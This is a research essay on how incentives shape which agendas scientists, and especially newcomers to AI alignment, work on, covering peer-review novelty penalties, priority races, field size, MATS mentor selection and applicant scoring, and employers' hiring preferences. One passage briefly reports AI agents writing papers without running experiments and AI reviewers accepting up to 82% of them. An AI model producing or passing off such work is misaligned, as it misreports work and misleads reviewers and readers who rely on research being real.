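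Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest and most distant reviewers differed by about one point, and because reviewers were assigned at random, expertise caused the difference. If only the closest experts had scored the proposals, the average proposal would have moved by more than 30 places in the ranking. The researchers found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests, and they think experts notice more flaws.

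Very novel proposals also received lower scores. The team measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjustments for topic, length and the author's publication record. Nearly all the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

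This part of the study is correlational, because novelty can't be randomly assigned, and it rests on 689 of the 2,130 scores. Boudreau and colleagues say they cannot rule out that very novel ideas are worse bets on average. If the pattern is real, though, the best way to please reviewers is to add something slightly new to familiar work. A popular agenda is a good place to do that because it has plenty of familiar work to add to.

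### Coming second costs less than scientists fear

In Kitcher's model, researchers leave a crowded method because they have to share the credit. The strength of that incentive depends on how much a scientist loses when someone else publishes first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this loss in structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database with dated records. They found 1,611 races in which separate teams had finished the same structure before either saw the other's result. The winners were very hard to predict from the teams' records, though they were not determined by chance.

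The losing paper in a race received 21% fewer citations than the winner, or 44% of the pair's total. This is far from the winner-takes-all reward that many models assume. But the 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed predicted a 59% penalty. They also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. This exaggerated fear of rivals may keep some researchers off crowded problems that they could safely have joined.

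Junior researchers have more reason to worry about losing a race, which reduced citations to a novice's later work by 34%, compared with 16% for a veteran's. Reputation also affects who gets credit. A well-known laboratory that beat an unknown one received 65% of the citations, but an unknown laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

Races also affect how carefully people work. *Race to the Bottom* (2025), by the same two economists, measures quality using the database's technical scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data. It uses facts known before the work began to predict how much attention each protein would attract, then compares proteins near the top of that ranking with those near the bottom. Proteins near the top were 60% more likely to be in a race. Teams finished their structures more than two months faster, and the structures scored about 0.7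 standard deviations worse.

Two results make a good case that competition, rather than the difficulty of solving promising proteins, explains why their structures tend to be of poorer quality. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker among publicly funded teams whose job was to cover a wide range of structures and who seldom published in journals. In a survey, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive an imagined project was, and scientists who thought they had more rivals said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

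Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, at about $120,000 per protein. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. The models in the previous section leave this cost out. They count how many people work on each method and assume that competition doesn't affect the quality of each person's work.

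### Leaders and classic papers can keep new ideas out

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studies what happens to a research area when its leading figure dies. It compares 3,076 small areas in which 452 eminent life scientists had worked, all of whom died while still active, with 31,142 similar areas whose leaders lived. A death, especially a sudden one, usually has nothing to do with the state of the research, so the comparison comes close to an experiment.

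Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star scientist died, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the area than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, the increase offset the decline. Many of the new contributors came from other fields and drew on different literature, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The study found no evidence that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep people out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive. Fewer outsiders entered areas where the star's collaborators were a close-knit group or controlled access to funding and publication, though the evidence for this is only suggestive.

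Jin and colleagues found that more newcomers enter an area when a leading scientist is honoured, while Azoulay and colleagues found that a leading scientist's death brings newcomers in. Both can be true if prestige attracts people who want to extend a leader's work and discourages those who would take the area in a different direction. Counting entrants doesn't distinguish these groups, so a fast-growing topic may still have few critics.

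A field's size alone may also protect established ideas. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers changes a lot from one year to the next, with a rank correlation of 0.25. At 100,000 papers a year, the ranking is more stable, with a correlation of 0.74. Between the same two field sizes, the share of disruptive papers falls from 49% to 13%. A paper is disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without also citing the work that came before it. Chu and Evans think that overloaded readers and reviewers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, which pushes authors to stay close to those papers.

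The evidence in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* is correlational. Its supplementary information discusses the main rival explanation, that fields settle on a fruitful set of ideas as they mature and then grow because of it. The association with field size remained after adjusting for time, but this explanation can't be ruled out. The result is also hard to reconcile with Jin's finding that the fastest-growing topics drew entrants from more varied backgrounds. Scale may explain part of the difference, since a subject such as applied physics contains many topics, and newcomers can move freely among them while the subject's classics stay the same.

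### Machine learning

In the best-known study of concentration in AI research, *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) used a statistical model to sort AI preprints by theme and measured how varied the themes were. They found that variety had stopped growing. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of themes than purely academic ones and had more influence. The companies specialised in deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large datasets, and did less work on other methods and on ethical questions. The link between company authorship and narrower research is a correlation too, since companies may hire people who already work on deep learning.

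Klinger and colleagues worried that the field was settling on one method too early. Deep learning has since far exceeded the limits its critics listed at the time, which strongly supports concentrating on it. But its history also supports spreading research across methods. Most of its key ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, and hardware and data took decades to catch up. If everyone had followed the most promising method in the meantime, nobody would have been ready to use those ideas.

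There is much less evidence on benchmark chasing, the habit of picking projects that will produce a better score on a standard test. Klinger and colleagues cite a 2019 warning by Lipton and Steinhardt that pressure to report record results was damaging the field's scholarship, but that doesn't show how many researchers change topic to get a better score. The incentive is clear enough, since a benchmark is a good example of Holmstrom and Milgrom's measured task, and an agenda that has one offers newcomers a quick way to show that they are good.

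ICLR, one of the leading machine learning conferences, received 19,525 valid submissions in 2026 and collected 76,139 reviews, just under four per paper. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, a paper about what happens when AI systems both write and review research. They also cite a 2025 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that language models focus more on technical soundness and less on novelty than human experts do. In another experiment they cite, AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers that AI agents had written without running any experiments.

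Liu and colleagues cite a study by Machado that seems to contradict Boudreau's. Among 139 Austrian grant proposals, human reviewers were more likely to select the ones that people had rated as novel, while the language model GPT-4o was not. But Boudreau's team measured novelty by counting unusual keyword pairs, while Machado used human ratings, which may be higher for proposals that the raters already liked. Liu and colleagues also describe Boudreau's novelty penalty as a result of random assignment, which overstates the evidence, because Boudreau's team randomised only which reviewers read which proposals.

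One theoretical model, which uses no new data, has authors choose between exploratory research and work designed to get accepted, while reviewers choose between checking carefully and relying on superficial signs of quality. In an invented example, designing work for acceptance benefits authors only if more than half of reviewers take shortcuts, and shortcuts benefit reviewers only if more than half of authors design work for acceptance. If both shares start at 40%, they fall towards zero. If both start at 60%, they rise until all authors design work for acceptance and all reviewers take shortcuts. The same rules can therefore sustain a healthy or an unhealthy field, depending on where it starts.

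Liu and colleagues do not claim that any real conference is in the bad state. If one were, agendas with standard experiments and familiar objections would presumably gain, because AI systems can easily produce that kind of paper and reviewers can quickly recognise it.

### How much of this applies to alignment

Alignment is a young field in which much of the discussion takes place on public forums and much of the hiring goes through personal referrals. Forums reduce the loss from a failed project because a researcher can still get some credit for posting a useful account of it. For illustration, if a project on a new link succeeds half the time and a conservative project always gets published, Foster's citation figures give expected rewards of 5.5 and 8.38 citations. The two projects have equal expected rewards if an account of the failure is worth about 5.8 citations, roughly two-thirds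 of a conservative paper. Whether a forum post is ever worth that much depends on whether employers read it.

Boudreau's most reliable finding, that reviewers were hard on work in their own area, probably applies less where referrals are used. If it held everywhere, it would work against popular agendas, which have the most experts. But the reviewers in that experiment didn't know whose work they were reading. Boudreau and colleagues mention an earlier study of NIH committees, whose members did know, that found a bias in favour of researchers close to them. A mentor recommending a former fellow is much more like those committee members than like Boudreau's reviewers.

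Tenure has mixed effects. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), an account of the Foster study, notes that a young researcher under pressure to publish frequently will favour incremental experiments. Alignment has few tenured posts, so many of its researchers are in that position, but it also has fewer long-established professors for outsiders to be wary of.

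Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences. Very large teams with expensive equipment, as in particle physics, may follow other patterns, and so may alignment groups inside AI companies that depend on access to unreleased models. But the areas they studied are similar in size to alignment agendas. A typical area had fewer than 80 related papers when its leader died, and the *Shallow review* lists 44 outputs on sparse coding for a single year. The nearest equivalent in alignment to a leader's death is a leader changing agenda or employer, but the comparison is loose because a living leader can take followers along.

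What the Chu and Evans result implies for alignment depends on which field you place alignment in. The two counts of AI safety papers in the first section are just under 1,000 and about 9,000 a year. On Chu and Evans's fitted curve, 49% of papers are disruptive in a field that publishes 1,000 a year and 27% in one that publishes 10,000. If alignment researchers mainly compete for the attention of machine learning reviewers, the relevant field is far larger than either count suggests, and the share of disruptive papers would be lower still.

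Protein researchers can also detect poor work caused by a race, because every structure in the database has a quality score and a later team can solve the protein again. Alignment has no such score for whether a result would make a powerful AI system safer. If researchers on a crowded agenda were cutting corners, the field might take much longer to notice, and the cost of fixing their work would be harder to estimate.

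## How does the supply of mentors shape what newcomers work on?

Many newcomers to alignment choose a topic by applying to a mentor for a project of about three months. The topics open to them depend on which senior researchers offer to mentor and which of those a fellowship accepts. MATS is the best-documented case, as its staff have published how they choose mentors, what fellows worked on and how applicants fared, though they changed their categories between cohorts.

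### Mentors first, then fellows

MATS chooses its mentors first, and the mentors then pick from the applicants. After the winter programme of 2023–24, its staff said they used this order mainly because they thought mentors were the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. They also said that funders care who the mentors are, so the choice of mentors partly determines how many fellows MATS can afford.

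That winter, MATS staff asked how much a prospective mentor's agenda would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe at the margin, and what trusted experts thought of it. They considered the person's experience, what the person would do without MATS, and how supporting them would affect the wider field. They also looked for "exploration value", the chance that an agenda could open up a new way of working if the field needed one. They recognised that the value of another mentor depended on which ones they had already picked.

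They also worried about steering the field by accident, because they had about 60 fellows in a field they estimated at 500 technical researchers. There is more reason to worry now, because MATS has moved to three cohorts a year and its *Summer 2026* page announced 120 fellows. If every cohort were that large, MATS would train 360 people a year, more than half the technical headcount of 2025.

For winter 2024–25, MATS asked 12 advisors from non-profits, AI companies, think-tanks and grant-makers to score mentor applicants from 1 to 10. Most applicants received at least four scores. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged 7 or more, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. For neglected areas, it paid special attention to specialists' scores. MATS staff describe this as a "chain of trust", in which advisors select mentors, mentors select fellows and fellows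 often select their own projects.

Averaging advisors' ratings favours agendas that nobody dislikes. If four advisors each give one applicant a 7 and give another 10, 9, 4 and 3, the first averages 7 and gets in under the rule of thumb, while the second averages 6.5 and gets in only if MATS wants more variety. Agendas with high exploration value may often get split ratings like the second applicant's, since people tend to disagree about unusual ideas.

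The advisors' fields could matter too. Five of the 12 worked on mechanistic interpretability and one on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are. Even so, the figures for that winter show that interpretability did not get easier treatment.

| Area | Mentors who applied | Mentors accepted | Share accepted | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
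| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |

Among mentors applying to MATS, interpretability had the most applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. The low rate may be deliberate, since MATS had decided a year earlier that it wanted fewer mechanistic interpretability mentors, or advisors may have given these applicants lower scores. The accepted interpretability mentors received more fellows each, which made up for part of the share the area had lost.

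### Whose time is scarce?

MATS has described mentor time as its limiting constraint, but in the same winter 87 people applied to mentor and together asked for 223 fellows, when MATS had about 80 places. For the next summer, 115 people applied to mentor. Money and highly rated mentors were harder to find than willing mentors. Some of the mentors MATS accepted also took fewer fellows than it offered them, and it ended up with 77 fellows even after going to its waiting list.

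MATS has nearly three requests for every place, so it and its advisors can choose. The mix of fellows' topics therefore partly reflects their judgement, not only which senior researchers volunteer. If they had divided the places in proportion to the mentors who applied, interpretability would have had 28% of fellows and governance 17%. The actual shares were 23% and 10%.

Mentor time is still scarce once the programme starts. In the winter of 2023–24, the median fellow reported two hours a week of contact with their mentor. Nearly all mentors (95%) said another fellow would take time away from their own projects. Mentors who give up research time have a good reason to assign projects that advance their own research. Many named this help with their research as a benefit of mentoring, though fewer than had expected it.

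MATS fellows vary a lot in how much say they have over their research direction. In a survey of the summer 2023 cohort, about a quarter reported total creative control, about a quarter had picked from a list or accepted an assigned project, and the rest were somewhere in between. The streams in the summer 2026 listing, each run by a mentor or group of mentors with a shared agenda, also differ in how much choice they give fellows. In one stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to fellows. A mentor in AI control proposes several projects and also accepts pitches.

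The "megastream" pools mentors from several organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the non-profit Redwood Research. Dozens of researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before they submit their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its main mentor. Fellows can pitch too, but they have only a few days to develop an idea that can compete with ones senior people have had for months.

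Fellows may also defer to mentors because they need their mentors' support afterwards. MATS considers mentors' endorsements when it decides who gets an extension. Its staff have noticed that fellows sometimes hide problems from mentors for this reason, and a fellow who doubts the whole topic has the same reason to keep quiet. The pressure may be mild, however, since MATS accepts roughly 80% of extension applicants.

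### How much of MATS is interpretability?

MATS has published several shares for interpretability, and they measure different things.

| Cohort | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | about 20% | Final projects involving mechanistic interpretability |
| Winter 2023–24 | 37% | Final talks featuring mechanistic interpretability |
| Winter 2023–24 | 52% | Final talks featuring interpretability of any kind |
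| Winter 2023–24 | 44% | Fellows' research that MATS classed as interpretability |
| Summer 2024 | 35% | Planned share of fellows' research |
| Winter 2024–25 | 23% | Fellows with a mentor in the interpretability track |

The first two rows are the most comparable because both come from fellows' final presentations. They suggest that mechanistic interpretability's share nearly doubled within two cohorts. The size of the increase is uncertain, though, because some summer projects counted under several headings and not every fellow's work appeared. The summer's 20% isn't comparable to the winter's 44% or 52%, because the winter figures include other kinds of interpretability.

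The 44% and 35% figures for interpretability's share at MATS are comparable, but the 35% was only planned. The 23% for the following winter counts fellows by their mentor's track, and MATS itself calls those tracks coarse. MATS staff were trying to reduce interpretability's share, and the figures fell by more than a change of definition would easily explain.

A single mentor can change these figures substantially. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, had 10 of the 63 fellows in the winter of 2023–24. If the 44% refers to fellows, about 28 of them worked on interpretability. Without Nanda's 10, the share among the remaining 53 would have been 34%, slightly below the 35% that MATS then set as its aim, though other interpretability mentors might have taken some of those 10 places.

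Nanda also trained many more people than he kept. He admitted 30 to a month of remote training, which ended in a research sprint, and accepted 10 of them into the main programme. Another 14 took the training knowing they had no chance of a place. The lectures covered the field's core techniques, including sparse autoencoders. In total, 44 people spent time that winter learning one mentor's approach to one agenda.

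A mentor's change of direction can also alter what fellows do without affecting the figures. For summer 2026, MATS described Nanda's stream as taking a pragmatic approach to interpretability, which can mean reading a model's written reasoning without studying its internals. A fellow in that stream might do quite different work from one who joined in early 2024, although both would count as interpretability fellows.

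MATS's newer categories don't show interpretability's share because the largest track, the empirical one, groups it with control, oversight, evaluations and several other kinds of work. MATS defines this track by its method, running machine learning experiments on models.

### What applicants want

Newcomers have preferences before they meet a mentor. In 2024, MATS compared the interests of 1,331 applicants with those of 54 potential mentors, and interpretability came first in both groups. When MATS staff reduced interpretability's share, they went against what most of the people involved seemed to want. Its share would probably have stayed larger if they had followed supply and demand.

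MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned admissions analysis (MATS, 2026), counts 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. Of these, 1,683 chose the empirical track, 687 theory, and 445 policy and strategy. Applicants could choose as many tracks as they liked with little extra effort, so the numbers overlap.

Still, 31% of applicants were willing to consider theory. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that more than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work, which would leave less than 20% for theory. A larger share of people may therefore be interested in theory than work on it. Choosing theory did not obviously hurt an applicant's chances either, since about 5.2% of those who chose it received an offer, compared with 6.4% of those who chose the empirical track. Many people chose both, though, and some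 of the 36 successful theory applicants must have received offers for empirical work.

MATS's analysis gives two different figures for how many people reached the last stage, where applicants choose particular streams. The page about stages gives 804, while the page on preferences, *Stream–applicant matching*, gives 1,059. Success rates from that stage onwards are therefore unreliable, but the counts of applications and of people who accepted a place are unaffected.

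Applicants' preferences formed partly in response to the projects on offer. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected projects and mentor streams from four fellowships and coded them by theme to see which research the field was backing. Garg describes applying for research jobs as reading one mentor's page after another, and treats each project as a clue to what senior people think matters. An applicant who learns about alignment from these pages may well come to want the projects they describe.

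### Do mentors shape taste, or does taste select mentors?

MATS fellows often end up on the topic they asked for. MATS reports that of the 108 people who accepted a place in summer 2026, 40 (37%) joined their first-choice stream and 66 (61%) joined one of their top three. Another 18 joined a stream not on their list, many of them because they had not submitted a list. Excluding those 18, 44% got their first choice.

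The other 24 people accepted a stream they had ranked fourth or lower. For them, a mentor's willingness to take them mattered more than their order of preference. But someone's first and fifth choices may both be control streams, so not all 24 necessarily changed topic.

Mentors also look for people who already work on their topic. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, one applicant's account of the summer 2024 round, reports that interviewers cared most about two of the applicant's earlier projects, a benchmark for making models forget dangerous knowledge and a set of tests of how well models act on their own. They asked little about software engineering or more conceptual work. The applicant concluded that experience close to a mentor's interests counts for much more than other kinds.

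By 2026, MATS had built a preference for directly relevant experience into its scoring. For the empirical track, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. The research score counted in full if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they applied to, at 85% if it was adjacent and at 60% if it was distant. An applicant switching from a distant topic could therefore score up to 20 percentage points lower overall than one with the same marks and directly relevant experience.

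Nanda's stream is evidence that mentors can also turn newcomers into specialists. In summer 2025, five of his eight fellows had little earlier experience with mechanistic interpretability. Seven former fellows now do interpretability research at leading AI companies. But they had all applied to work on it, and the application requires about 12 hours of work on an interpretability problem. They were already interested in the area before they met Nanda, who gave them skills and a career in it.

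Many MATS fellows would not have been doing alignment research without the programme. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 cohort what they would most likely have been doing otherwise, 24% said independent alignment research and 13% said alignment research with another mentor. Another 21% said they would have been working at a technology company on something other than alignment. So for perhaps six in ten fellows, working with a mentor did not pull them away from another alignment agenda, at least in the short run.

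Applicants probably choose the broad area largely on their own, and mentors then strongly influence the problem and method within it. The supply of mentors would therefore matter most for people with several interests or no particular interest, who go wherever there is a place.

Over several cohorts, selection can have lasting effects without anyone changing their mind, as in O'Connor's simulation, where laboratories spread by training successors. Arthur Conmy trained in Nanda's stream, now works for him at Google DeepMind and runs his own MATS stream. According to MATS, Conmy also interviews people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda can't take. The two streams differ, though, because Conmy's fellows test whether interpretability techniques beat simpler ones.

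MATS could test the two explanations with records it already has. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 applicants highly enough to consider them for a place. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. If, two years later, those who never got a place were working on much the same topics as the fellows, the mentors had mainly selected people who were already heading toward those topics. If they had scattered across other agendas, the mentors probably influenced what the fellows worked on. Higher-ranked applicants tend to be stronger, so the comparison would need care.

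*Where do AI safety fellows go*, an analysis of more than 600 fellowship alumni, suggests that others study how fellowships differ in the specialisms they select. Data on alumni can answer that question, but not what would have happened to the people a fellowship turned down.

### Programmes that match people differently

Other fellowships give newcomers more freedom to choose a topic, at least on paper. GovAI, a research centre that studies how to govern AI, wrote in its *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026) that its autumn 2025 fellows in Washington did a project "of their choice". Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) used the phrase "under expert guidance" instead. This could be a real change or just different wording, and both groups had supervisors. Some of the winter fellows moved into entirely new areas, while others extended their earlier work. Free choice may also be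 easier in governance research, where a fellow rarely needs a mentor's code or access to an unreleased model.

The technical governance group at ERA, a fellowship based in Cambridge, England, works on a wide range of topics. ERA's *Our Fellows* lists a project on gaps in AI safety across languages, by someone with a decade in finance, and one on "reliance drills" to monitor how dependent people have become on AI. Another fellow, whose most recent work centres on interpretability and deceptive alignment, studied how experts see AI safety. That project differs from the fellow's specialism, so a fellowship need not determine what a person works on. But the list doesn't show who thought of each project, and ERA's supervisors may have influenced these choices as much as MATS's mentors do.

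Mentor-led programmes have the most trouble supporting an agenda that has no mentor yet. MATS uses the term "Connector" for a researcher who links exploratory theory to experiments and sometimes starts a new agenda. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a leader of MATS says that MATS is far from ideal for training Connectors, because its main programme lasted 10 weeks, while Connectors need 12 to 24 months, and because it picks fellows to fit established mentors. PIBBSS, the fellowship that the post supports, brings in researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences, who are more likely to arrive with questions that no alignment mentor is working on.

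## What do employers and grant-makers reward in a junior researcher?

After a fellowship of about three months, a new researcher needs a job, a grant or a place on another programme. If employers and funders prefer candidates from established agendas, fellows have a reason to choose such an agenda from the start. Most of the evidence about their preferences comes from MATS, which interviewed employers and funders in early 2024 and again in late 2025. Neither set of interviews counted vacancies or tracked who got hired, so both show only what the interviewees think they want.

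### Iterators are easier to hire

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues, draws on interviews with 31 experts, including senior researchers, organisation leaders and funders. It describes three kinds of researcher. A *Connector* may start a new agenda. An *Iterator* runs experiments quickly, usually within an existing agenda. An *Amplifier* knows enough to do research but is most useful managing people and projects. Different organisations wanted different kinds.

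| Type of organisation | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Safety teams at the large companies had more experiments waiting than people to run them. Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's idea and had little need for another. Academics valued Connectors more than either group did, though they too mainly wanted Iterators.

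These preferences make sense for each employer, but together they leave few jobs for a junior researcher who wants to start a new agenda. Employers do have some reason to be wary of such researchers. One interviewee complained that many people with big ideas have poor ones, and yams and colleagues think inexperienced Connectors tend not to contribute much.

Iterators are also easier for outsiders to recognise. If two postdocs have spent the same time in academia and one has many more papers of similar quality, yams and colleagues would call that one the better Iterator. The most widely accepted way to identify a Connector was for several experts to talk with the person, usually over weeks. After the study, MATS decided to favour Iterators in its own selection, partly because it could identify, train and place them more easily.

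In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators who could work on established agendas. Teichman argued that training people who set agendas might be worth more to the field than adding people to existing agendas. Most of these employers also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the daily work of running experiments.

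It is unclear how far a newcomer should trust that forecast. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, made a different one around the start of 2026 in an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Kidd said almost nobody hires Connectors, because the good ones already lead organisations, and predicted that Amplifiers would be most in demand within a year or two. Interviewees in 2024 also disagreed about future needs. Teichman calls the later study a synthesis of impressions, and MATS had not formally checked how well the earlier one held up.

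### References and large agendas

Teichman's interviewees described a shortage of senior people. Each can supervise only a few juniors, so employers look for candidates who need little supervision and try hard to avoid hiring mistakes. Employers considered their own experience of working with a candidate, or a trusted colleague's, the best evidence, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications.

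A reference has to come from someone whose standards the employer knows. Interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors praise all their students. They also found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision, so they needed the mentor's opinion as well as the finished project.

Hiring that relies on personal recommendations can favour agendas with many senior people. Suppose that ten senior researchers work on one agenda and two on another, and that those on the same agenda know and trust one another. A mentor on the larger agenda can recommend a fellow to nine people who know how to interpret the recommendation, compared with one for a mentor on the smaller agenda.

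If one agenda has a single senior researcher and another has nine, and each senior researcher trains one fellow and hires one, the average fellow's chance of a job is the same on both agendas. But a fellow on the small agenda depends on one person's budget and plans, while a fellow on the large one can apply to nine people. This makes the large agenda the safer career choice, even though it has no more jobs per fellow. It may still look safer after so many fellows have joined that their average chance of a job is lower.

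A reference from a famous mentor on a small agenda may help a junior researcher more than one from an obscure mentor on a large agenda. A reference for good general research skills can also help someone move between small and large agendas.

Applicants with connections in AI safety do better in MATS admissions, but the data don't establish why. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026) reports that 250 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 had a referee at an AI safety organisation. Mentors ranked 19.6% of these applicants as candidates for a place, compared with 7.2% of the others. Applicants with such referees probably also had more relevant experience, which could explain much of the gap.

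MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026) found that, in the preceding cohort, reviewers' scores explained 18.3% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of 59 fellows. Adding whether a fellow had a referee at an AI safety organisation did not raise that figure. Such a referee seems to have told MATS little that reviewers hadn't already seen in the application. This is only a partial check, because the sample is small and mentors' ratings aren't the same as employers' decisions.

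### How much do papers matter?

In *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, fellows named their publication record more often than any other obstacle to a successful alignment career. At the end of the programme, 75% named it, a larger share than at the start.

Over 60% of the next cohort (winter 2023–24) named it at the end. It was still the most common obstacle, but this time the share had fallen during the programme. MATS staff suggested that fellows had focused more deliberately on a publishable project instead of repeatedly changing direction or doing work they couldn't publish.

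If the staff are right, wanting to publish a paper influenced what fellows worked on. Their explanation matched what they had seen of the fellows, but the survey had no question about it. Mechanistic interpretability's share of fellows' projects nearly doubled between the same two cohorts. That could be because fellows found it easier to publish on, but a change in mentors would be a simpler explanation.

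Papers can still help applicants even though employers prefer trusted references. Kidd's list of what people need to get hired starts with a good piece of finished work, followed by technical skill and references from trusted people. Kidd also warned that attending MATS without producing something good is often not enough. A mentor can write a more convincing reference for someone who has finished a project, so a paper may help even when the reference decides who gets hired.

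Papers also help people get into a fellowship. MATS had reviewers score applicants' publication records, and *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (MATS, 2026) found that this score was the strongest predictor of later publication in the two most recent cohorts studied. The result is tentative because only 23 of the 108 fellows in that analysis had published since the programme. MATS still recommended keeping a similar question, which favours applicants who have already worked on something publishable.

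MATS alumni named skills and credentials about equally often when asked how the program had helped them. In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, analysed in MATS (2026), 32 respondents named greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

Skill has the highest count in this survey's table, but the written summary puts connections and résumé ahead of it. The summary could be right only if it adds the counts for résumé, connections and references, which come to 75. But the 123 alumni gave 126 answers, so some must have named more than one benefit. Those 75 answers may therefore have come from fewer than 75 people.

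The survey also includes some evidence that junior researchers can get hired without a new paper. Of the 33 respondents from the two most recent cohorts, 12 had published since the programme, while the table shows 32 working at an AI safety organisation. The figure of 32 is doubtful, because the summary puts employment between 50% and a little over 80%. Even at 50%, more respondents had jobs than new publications, though earlier papers may have helped some of them.

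Answering was voluntary, and MATS thinks that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond, so it treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. Outcome figures for other programmes are often harder to check. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* criticises the organisations with the most money for sharing the fewest details, and names MATS among the programmes that publish reports.

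### The cost of changing agenda

MATS's score for empirical-track applicants in summer 2026, which discounted less relevant research experience, ran from 0 to 4:

score = 0.50 × r × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × S

R is research skill, S is soft skills, and T is technical skill, a weighted average of machine learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). The multiplier r is the relevance discount, where 1.0 means no discount. A language model graded the applications against set criteria, and roughly the 600 highest scorers went on to the last stage, where mentors chose among them.

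Suppose a researcher has done excellent work on one agenda and would score 4 for research skill, 3 for technical skill and 3 for soft skills. The table shows this person's score for three possible applications.

| Streams chosen | Research | Technical | Soft skills | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own agenda (r = 1.0) | 2.00 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 3.50 |
| An adjacent agenda (r = 0.85) | 1.70 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 3.20 |
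| A distant agenda (r = 0.60) | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 2.70 |

The same researcher scores 0.80 points lower when applying to work on a distant agenda, and perfect marks for technical and soft skills would recover only 0.50 of those points. On the distant agenda, this researcher ties with someone who has direct experience and the same technical and soft skills but a research mark of only 2.4.

The effect on the person's chances could be large, depending on how close together the applicants' scores are. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* (2026) divides the track's applicants into fifths by score. In the top fifth, 99.7% reached the last stage and mentors ranked 28.7% as candidates for a place, compared with 31.2% and 3.0% in the middle fifth.

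MATS staff chose the weights and multipliers by judgement, then tested them in *Are the composite weights right?* (2026). None of the other values they tried for adjacent and distant experience predicted noticeably better whom mentors would rank. So the discount fits mentors' preferences, but the test doesn't show whether people who change agenda do worse research. A mentor with three months to finish a project can reasonably prefer someone who already knows the methods.

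Research skill also helps applicants more in some agendas than in others. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) estimates how much each attribute raises an applicant's chance of a ranking from a given group of streams. When research skill, after the relevance discount, rises by one standard deviation, the odds of a ranking are about 2.2 times as high in interpretability, 1.3 times in control and oversight, and 1.1 times in evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

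By these figures, interpretability may be the hardest of the three for an outsider to enter, while evaluations mentors seem fairly relaxed about past research. But the score used to choose finalists applies the same discount to all three, so someone leaving interpretability for evaluations could be cut before meeting mentors who might not have minded the change much. The estimates can't separate relevance from skill, and only 41 interpretability applicants received a ranking, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

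### Which comes first, the agenda or the job?

MATS fellows may join popular agendas because AI companies hire for them, or they may want jobs at those companies because their agenda is strongest there. A public exchange in 2024 set out both views. It began with a survey of which organisations fellows wanted at a careers fair, in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ranked highest. An AI policy researcher doubted that most fellows would do the most good at these companies.

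One of MATS's leaders replied that most of the fellows were working on agendas whose leading teams were at these companies, mainly interpretability, oversight and control. Fellows seemed happy to consider government institutes and evaluation organisations but preferred to continue their current research, so on this account they choose jobs to fit their agendas.

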